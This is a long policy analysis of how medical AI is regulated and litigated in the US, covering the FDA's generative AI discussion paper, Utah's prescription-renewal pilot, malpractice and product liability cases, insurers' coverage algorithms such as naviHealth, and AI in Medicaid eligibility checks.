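The FDA would judge a product's risk on two axes. The first is what the product does. In order of rising risk, it could give information that doesn't direct the user, such as a heart risk score, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks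 low, while advice on whether chest pain calls for an emergency visit ranks high. Among AIs that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Wording alone might not lower a product's rating. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes the FDA's view that "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. The agency also asks how to treat conversations that begin with general information and drift toward instructions. The FDA's view would make it harder for a company to rely on disclaimers if its product counts as a device.

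For review before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach that borrows from medical training, because nobody can test a chatbot on every question a user might type, just as examiners don't test a doctor on every possible case. The company would first run benchmarks on the finished product. These might test whether it recognizes an emergency, admits uncertainty, resists attempts to push it outside its role and works equally well for people with different accents. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could use past patients' data, run the product in a clinic without letting its output affect care, have actors play patients or ask clinicians to judge real cases. It could also conduct a full prospective study, though the FDA doesn't expect one for every device.

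The same logic would help the developer of the chest X-ray tool, who could test a well-chosen sample of abilities. But the paper is about generative AI, so it would not directly help with a conventional detector.

The standard of comparison matters as much as the tests. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing many devices with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A panel would usually be harder to match, because its members can correct one another's mistakes. The median clinician is closer to the care a patient would otherwise get, but a device could meet that standard and still do worse than nearly half of all clinicians.

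The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. The company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells services to such companies, strongly supports the exchange, arguing that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company. Patients would bear the added uncertainty until the monitoring detected a fault. Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the exchange, because it has suggested similar ones before and been reluctant to follow through. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority.

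Another proposal covers foundation models, the general-purpose systems that many medical products run on. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model may know little about how that model was trained or when it will change. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file with this information, and the medical company could refer to the file in its application. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a maker of gel capsules that tells the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. The file would not clear the model for any medical use, so the medical company would still have to prove that its product works.

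The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how the two axes relate to Classes I to III, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm thinks formal policy could take months or years. In *AI in Medicine*, Martin (2026), a student fellow at a Harvard health law center, wants the agency to act sooner on ChatGPT Health. Martin argues that it is already an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms.

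In the meantime, the FDA's decisions on individual products will shape its policy. Langlotz said in 2024 that he saw no clear path to approval for large language models that solve general clinical problems. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model. Innolitics describes its function as narrow and supervised by a clinician, with a fixed protocol behind the conversation, so the clearance does not yet disprove Langlotz's point about general medical advice.

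### How Stanford's positions compare

The 16 scholars who responded to the paper on October 19 include Langlotz, Mello, Shah and the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou. Stanford HAI says their response offers policy recommendations for regulating these devices. Stanford's earlier work is relevant to several of the FDA's questions.

The FDA's interest in monitoring products after sale matches the emphasis at the 2024 workshop, and its two axes could distinguish risks more finely, as some participants wanted. Its plan to test the finished product fits the complaint in the 2025 filing that researchers often test a different version from the one people use. The FDA is also considering whether qualified independent organizations could help with testing, which is similar to the request in the filing for an outside evaluator.

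The FDA's proposal is less open than workshop participants wanted. They asked for information that would help hospitals choose products, but a confidential file would help only the FDA's reviewers. According to the 2025 filing, no existing benchmark was good enough to certify a model as a therapist, and benchmarks measure a model's behavior rather than whether patients improve. The FDA would therefore need to rely heavily on studies with patients when reviewing therapy products.

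### Utah and the choice between device and professional

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is a practical case of the workshop's question about devices and professionals. Physicians validate the AI's decisions at first, but Mello expects the pilot to become one of medicine's first large deployments of an autonomous system, according to Stanford HAI's summary of her article. The AI would then move from acting under supervision to acting alone on the FDA's scale. Associations of physicians and pharmacists objected that AI "should NOT be making care decisions".

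Utah relied on its power over professional conduct, and the initial period of physician review resembles a doctor's supervised training. The comparison is weaker when something goes wrong, because a state board can suspend one careless doctor, but a fault in this software could affect every patient who uses it. An update could also introduce a new fault after the physicians stop checking. Device regulation is better suited to those risks because the FDA can require review of important changes. Utah's promise not to enforce its conduct laws has no effect on federal law, so it doesn't determine whether the software is a device.

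A sensible system would probably draw on both models. It could test the AI's judgment much as examiners test a doctor's, and control software changes as the FDA does for devices. The FDA's competency approach moves in this direction. The agency cites a proposal for licensing AI by Robert Wachter and two colleagues. Wachter warned the RAISE Health Symposium about "false reassurance".

### Arguments for lighter regulation

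Business groups accept much of the FDA's reasoning but want to limit its legal consequences. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a product operates and how much harm its errors could cause. It wants the FDA to use those factors to decide what evidence a company needs, without creating a new classification system. It argues that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risks. This concern is reasonable, but the Chamber's approach would keep the broad Class II that troubled some workshop participants.

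The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It says the FDA should consider what safeguards apply before the product's output leads to a clinical decision. This approach works for information a patient will discuss at a later appointment, but less well for a therapy chatbot used with no clinician to catch a mistake.

The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims about "competency". Narrower claims are easier to verify, but a product with hundreds of uses would need a long list of tests, a problem the X-ray developer already faces. CTA, a technology industry association, wants the FDA to try existing frameworks first but acknowledges they will probably need "meaningful adaptation". Hospitals are also worried about cost, and 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices and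 to address the limited resources of rural and safety-net hospitals.

A petition before the FDA would go much further, exempting certain radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review. *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), from the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, describes this as an exemption from "FDA Regulation and Safeguards". The market-based case for such a change is that hospitals won't keep paying for tools that fail, and that easier entry will bring more competition and lower prices. But Langlotz found that even with FDA review, radiologists struggle to judge which products will work for them. The market could screen out more of the tools that fail if companies had to publish comparable test results, but hospitals would still need the staff to interpret them.

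## Responsibility for errors in treatment and insurance decisions

FDA review and hospital vetting will not stop every error, and some injured patients will sue. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so it is hard to predict who would have to pay.

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, a 2024 HAI policy brief by Mello and Neel Guha, draws on older disputes over software. Guha was then studying for degrees in law and computer science at Stanford. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and analyzed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, including some decisions outside health care. The decisions show how judges reason, but not how often AI harms patients or how often patients receive compensation, because claims that settle early usually leave no judicial opinion.

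### What the cases show

Some patients sued over faulty software for managing care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a drug-management program's confusing interface led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they had not. Others sued over software inside medical devices, including an infusion pump that gave a lethal dose of morphine after a reprogramming error. A third group of cases involved software that doctors consulted when making decisions about a patient, as they do with many clinical AI tools.

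Mello and Guha's main example from this last group is *Sampson v. HeartWise*. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to an Alabama clinic in August 2015, worried that he had inherited the heart defect that killed his father. Staff ran several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a Texas company whose software marked each result normal or abnormal. The report rated his heart ultrasound normal. He died that October of a congenital heart condition.

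Mello and Guha write that the claim against the doctors could go to trial on the theory that the doctors should have questioned the output or reached the right answer themselves. They say the negligence claim against HeartWise failed because its license left final decisions to the doctors and HeartWise was not a health care provider under state law.

The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* supports a narrower reading. The court revived the claim against the doctors because the doctors had never asked the trial judge to reject it, so the justices did not decide whether trusting the software was negligent. The license helped HeartWise, but so did the lack of evidence against its product. Sampson's widow had not alleged that the software was inaccurate, and her cardiology expert blamed the clinic for using a program designed for people in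 their fifties on a man of 29. The court also let her pursue a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising. *Sampson* therefore offers little guidance on the liability of a developer whose algorithm was clearly wrong.

Mello and Guha found three trends across the cases. Patients struggle in court when they can't identify a specific design defect, because showing that the software made an error is not enough. Algorithms work better for some groups of patients than others, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted the output for a particular patient. Courts do not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a simple program could govern a very different one.

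### What a patient must prove

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. A doctor clearly owes a duty to a patient, but it is hard to prove that the doctor acted unreasonably by following or overruling the software when nobody can see how it produced its answer.

Courts have traditionally compared a doctor with others in the same specialty. In the teaching presentation *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello points to a 2024 restatement of malpractice law in which the standard is instead what the profession regards as competent. Restatements are influential summaries by legal scholars, but they bind a court only if it adopts them. Under this one, a doctor who accepted AI output without checking it could not avoid liability just because most colleagues did the same.

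A hospital may be liable for failing to maintain software or to train its staff. In one case that Mello and Guha describe, patients accused an Atlanta hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. A patient who sues a hospital over an opaque model might also have to show that proper vetting would have revealed a fault that even the developer can't explain.

The developer is often the hardest party to sue. It can argue that it owed the patient no duty because a doctor made the final decision. The patient could instead claim that the product was defective, but courts have hesitated to treat intangible software as a product. Most states require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available, and that proof is difficult to find without access to the model. The patient must also show that the defect caused the injury. If doctors using the tool generally do better than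 doctors without it, the developer can argue that the patient might have fared no better without AI.

### When federal law blocks a claim

Mello and Guha write that preemption bars state injury claims over certain devices the FDA has "cleared". That wording is misleading because the Supreme Court treats clearance and approval differently.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), a case about a catheter, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law bars state claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of a device with premarket approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the bar covers only state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, which leaves room for some claims that a manufacturer broke federal rules.

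The law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) notes that the justices distinguished *Riegel* from their 1996 decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, which allowed claims over the design and labeling of devices with 510(k) clearance. The Court reasoned that clearance tests equivalence, not safety. Since few AI devices go through premarket approval, preemption should block few claims about them.

FDA oversight might help patients sue. In *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, Evans and Pasquale argue that software the FDA regulates seems to count as a medical product rather than an information service. If courts agree, a developer with 510(k) clearance would lose one of its main defenses without gaining the protection of preemption.

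### Estimating a tool's liability risk

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to assess each tool separately using four factors:

- how likely it is to make errors, and of what kind;
- how likely a person or another system is to catch an error in time;
- how much harm an uncaught error could do;
- how likely an injured patient is to win compensation.

A teaching case in Mello's presentation shows how the factors interact. A hospital uses a tool called VitalSign to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes it scans 60 variables in a patient's record, and it alerts the nurse if it predicts at least a 25% risk. Previously, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a less accurate calculator. One patient, Mr. Park, develops sepsis after surgery, but VitalSign sends no alert. By the time his nurse notices that he is getting worse, he is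 severely ill, and he dies.

VitalSign is more accurate than the old calculator, but it may do worse for patients like Mr. Park, whose health conditions and recent surgery gave him unusual vital signs. The threshold also makes some misses inevitable. Patients with a predicted risk of 20% trigger no alert, but if the predictions are accurate, one in five of them will develop sepsis.

The nurse has little chance to catch the error because she has no output to check. A tool that scans 96 times a day may also lead her to assume that a patient is safe when no alert appears. The hospital could have reduced this risk by also keeping the old screening. The potential harm is severe because sepsis worsens quickly.

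Compensation is harder to predict. The family has lost a relative, but the defendants could argue that the old method would have missed his sepsis too. Much would depend on what the hospital had told its nurses about the tool's weaknesses.

The fourth factor measures the hospital's legal exposure, which can differ from the danger to patients. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports Mello's view that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers can't prove that the opaque model caused the harm. A hospital that cared only about lawsuits might choose the worse tool. To protect patients, hospitals should give the first three factors more weight when deciding how closely to monitor a tool.

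Mello does not want fear of lawsuits to keep doctors from using good tools. In Stanford Health Policy's *Legal Risks and Rewards of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, an account of her talks at the 2025 Health AI Week, she says that basic responsible practices can protect physicians "fairly well". She recommends recording which version of a tool a clinician used, what advice it gave and why the clinician accepted or rejected it.

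### Contracts between hospitals and developers

Before anyone gets hurt, a hospital can settle some questions of responsibility through an indemnification clause, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover certain losses of the other. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output, while hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. Mr. Park's family could still sue the hospital, which would then try to recover the money from the developer. The two might disagree about whether the 25% threshold was part of the model's design or a setting the hospital chose. Mello and Guha also recommend minimum insurance requirements, because a developer without money could not pay what it had promised.

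The contract can also require disclosure. Mello and Guha want developers to explain what data the model is designed for, how they validated it and how hospitals should audit it. Mello's presentation adds more pointed questions, such as whether the developer tested enough patients in each subgroup and what problems it would train users to look for.

Mello and Guha believed that hospitals could win these terms because it was a "buyer's market", with many developers competing for contracts and access to patient data. But in September 2025, Mello told the House that the law lets developers disclaim liability and warranties when they license their tools, so they have little incentive to reveal weaknesses and face little consequence when things go wrong.

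The two statements are compatible, because a hospital with enough bargaining power can demand that a developer drop its disclaimer. Stanford probably has that power. A small hospital may not have a lawyer who knows what to ask for, and one that gets its AI from its records vendor can't easily switch to another supplier. Mello and Guha give no figures on how often hospitals obtain indemnification. If the buyer's market had worked well for most hospitals, Mello would have had less reason to ask Congress for mandatory disclosure.

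Developers are also getting legal advice on how to protect themselves. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson* as a case in which license terms helped a developer. The firm suggests that developers make clear in marketing and training that AI should not replace independent medical judgment. This warning is sound medical advice, but it also moves responsibility to clinicians, who may not have time to check the output.

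### How well courts will cope

Courts have started to allow product liability claims over some AI. In *Garcia*, a mother alleged that the design and content of the chatbot Character.AI caused her son's death. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report that the developers called the chatbot a service, but the court treated it as a product because she alleged harm from design defects.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, *Winters v. OpenAI* combines product liability with a claim that OpenAI broke California laws on AI and health, and seeks to hold executives personally liable for safety decisions. The court has grouped it with other ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. These suits may weaken the argument that software is not a product, but they involve chatbots that people use directly. The developer of a hospital tool could still argue that a doctor made the final decision.

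Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the JAMA Summit report, stressed the obstacles for patients when it came out in October 2025. Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (2025) quotes him as saying that defendants may "point to one another as the party at fault" and may have contracts that reallocate liability. Mello, another co-author, said that courts were well equipped to resolve the legal issues, but that doing so would take time and produce inconsistent results at first, raising costs for everyone involved.

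Mello may be right that judges can adapt their doctrines, as they have for earlier technologies, but Cohen's objection is partly about evidence. Even a judge who accepts that software is a product can't identify a design defect if neither side can explain the model. Disclosure and record-keeping rules would help with that problem more than a new legal test would.

### The naviHealth case

Insurers also use AI in decisions that can harm patients. Before paying for care, an insurer may check whether the care is medically necessary and covered. This is called utilization review, and a review done before treatment is called prior authorization. A wrongful denial can delay treatment or leave the patient with the bill.

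The best-known dispute concerns naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare bought in 2020. The company supplied Medicare Advantage plans with an algorithm for deciding how much care older patients needed after leaving the hospital. Mello told the Senate that human reviewers made the final decisions in theory but had little discretion in practice to overrule the algorithm. Reviewers may therefore notice an error but be unable to correct it. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited an investigation that found UnitedHealthcare had pressured employees to follow the algorithm strictly, even against doctors' orders, according to her office's *Warren Calls Out Medicare Advantage Insurers for Using AI to Deny Care* (2024).

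Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over the algorithm nH Predict. The families allege that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing (Killoran and Park, 2026, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*). UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and never made coverage decisions.

CMS responded to such practices with a rule for Medicare Advantage. Plans must base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, and may not use an algorithm that ignores them. A medical professional must also review the decision. Mello welcomed the rule but told senators that it left important questions open about how free reviewers must be to overrule the algorithm, whether the algorithm must consider if a patient has help at home, and whether insurers must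 disclose the algorithm.

She also supported CMS's plan to audit denials more closely in 2024. She cited the federal program for electronic health records as an example of clearer rules, since it had defined "meaningful use" in detail instead of leaving hospitals to interpret it. Warren wanted CMS to ban these algorithms from coverage decisions until it could verify that they followed Medicare's rules. A ban would protect patients from bad denials, but it would also delay tools that only speed approvals, unless CMS treated them separately.

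### Benefits and risks for patients

The HAI brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between approvals and denials. It cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large insurers used AI for some operational purpose, including 37% for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

The strongest argument for these tools is that most requests succeed anyway. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Software could approve the obvious cases at once and leave human reviewers more time for the difficult ones. AI could also help doctors' offices submit complete requests and draft appeals. In Medicare Advantage, about 82% of appeals succeed, but few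 patients appeal. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so this rate can't be applied to all denials.

Insurers say that they are unfairly vilified and that medical professionals make the final decision on denials. Mello replies that insurers "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims". Insurers also have a financial motive. KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* reports that executives at nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would help save money. Everyone would benefit if the savings came from less paperwork, but saving money through more denials would hurt patients.

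Mello and colleagues identify several ways the tools could make denials worse. An AI summary may suggest the "right" answer before the reviewer has considered the evidence. A model trained on past decisions may repeat past mistakes, and medical records often lack information about a patient's support at home. If an insurer has often rejected appeals for a certain treatment, a tool that predicts whether appeals will succeed may advise doctors not to appeal, which gives the insurer an incentive to keep denying the treatment.

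Oversight is also limited. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors or hospitals when they have used AI. One large insurer has about 1,000 AI tools, which is too many to supervise meaningfully, according to the brief.

### Proposals for insurers

Mello and colleagues want insurers to vet and monitor their tools, much as Mello proposed for hospitals. They want insurers to check the tools for bias as well as speed, and to train the staff who use them. They also want regulators to make insurers disclose which tools they used, how they used them and the results.

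The brief's most demanding proposal would require insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would have to assess complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. The brief acknowledges that this would save less time. The workload might still be manageable, since fewer than 70 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage requests end in denial, though reviewers would also have to handle difficult requests that they eventually approve.

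The AI would still have some influence under the proposal. If software approves every easy case, reviewers know that it did not approve the files they receive, and they might treat that as a reason to deny them. Insurers could test for this by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved and checking whether reviewers deny them.

### Rules and lawsuits in late 2026

According to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, CMS guidelines on prior authorization software apply only to organizations the agency regulates. Mello and colleagues write that even in Medicare Advantage, the rules do not require plans to have a process for ensuring they meet the standards.

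State insurance regulators have pushed for stronger AI governance, and KFF Health News reports that both Republican and Democratic states want to limit AI in insurance. The Trump administration is trying to override state regulation of AI while testing AI in prior authorization for Medicare itself. If it overrides state rules without setting stronger federal standards, many patients outside Medicare Advantage could lose their main protection.

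The suit against UnitedHealth was still unresolved in September 2026. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the suit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. That information could show how often reviewers departed from the algorithm, which would test UnitedHealth's claim that the algorithm was only a guide.

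### Medicaid eligibility checks

States also decide who gets coverage at all. A 2025 federal law requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or do other qualifying activities, generally for at least 80 hours a month, or prove that they are exempt. States must also check eligibility at least twice a year. By January 2027, 44 state programs must reassess millions of people under the new criteria.

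Six state agencies have decided to use AI to implement Medicaid work requirements and 21 are considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, which summarizes a September 2026 paper by Mello and the doctoral student Himaja Nagireddy. Mello and Nagireddy recommend starting with tasks that AI does well, such as extracting hours from a scanned paystub, and letting it approve clear cases. They consider it riskier to let AI judge "medical frailty", an exemption that depends on whether a condition significantly impairs someone's ability to work.

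Mello and Nagireddy also worry about the companies selling the systems. Thirty states plan to stay with their existing vendors, and 16 of those report using a company whose earlier eligibility algorithms made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. They suggest a public website comparing products and monthly reports on errors and appeals.

Federal penalties make the problem harder because they apply only to errors that keep ineligible people enrolled. Starting in 2029, states will pay if their rate of these errors exceeds 3%. In a hypothetical example, a predictive model with a lenient cutoff leaves 4% of enrollees ineligible and wrongly removes 100 people, while a strict cutoff leaves 2% ineligible and wrongly removes 600. The state would avoid the penalty by choosing the strict cutoff, even though 500 more eligible people would lose coverage.

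Mello and Nagireddy argue that models should minimize wrongful removals and that states, not vendors, should set the cutoffs. Under the current penalties, a state that followed this advice could lose money. Congress could resolve this conflict by also counting wrongful removals as errors.
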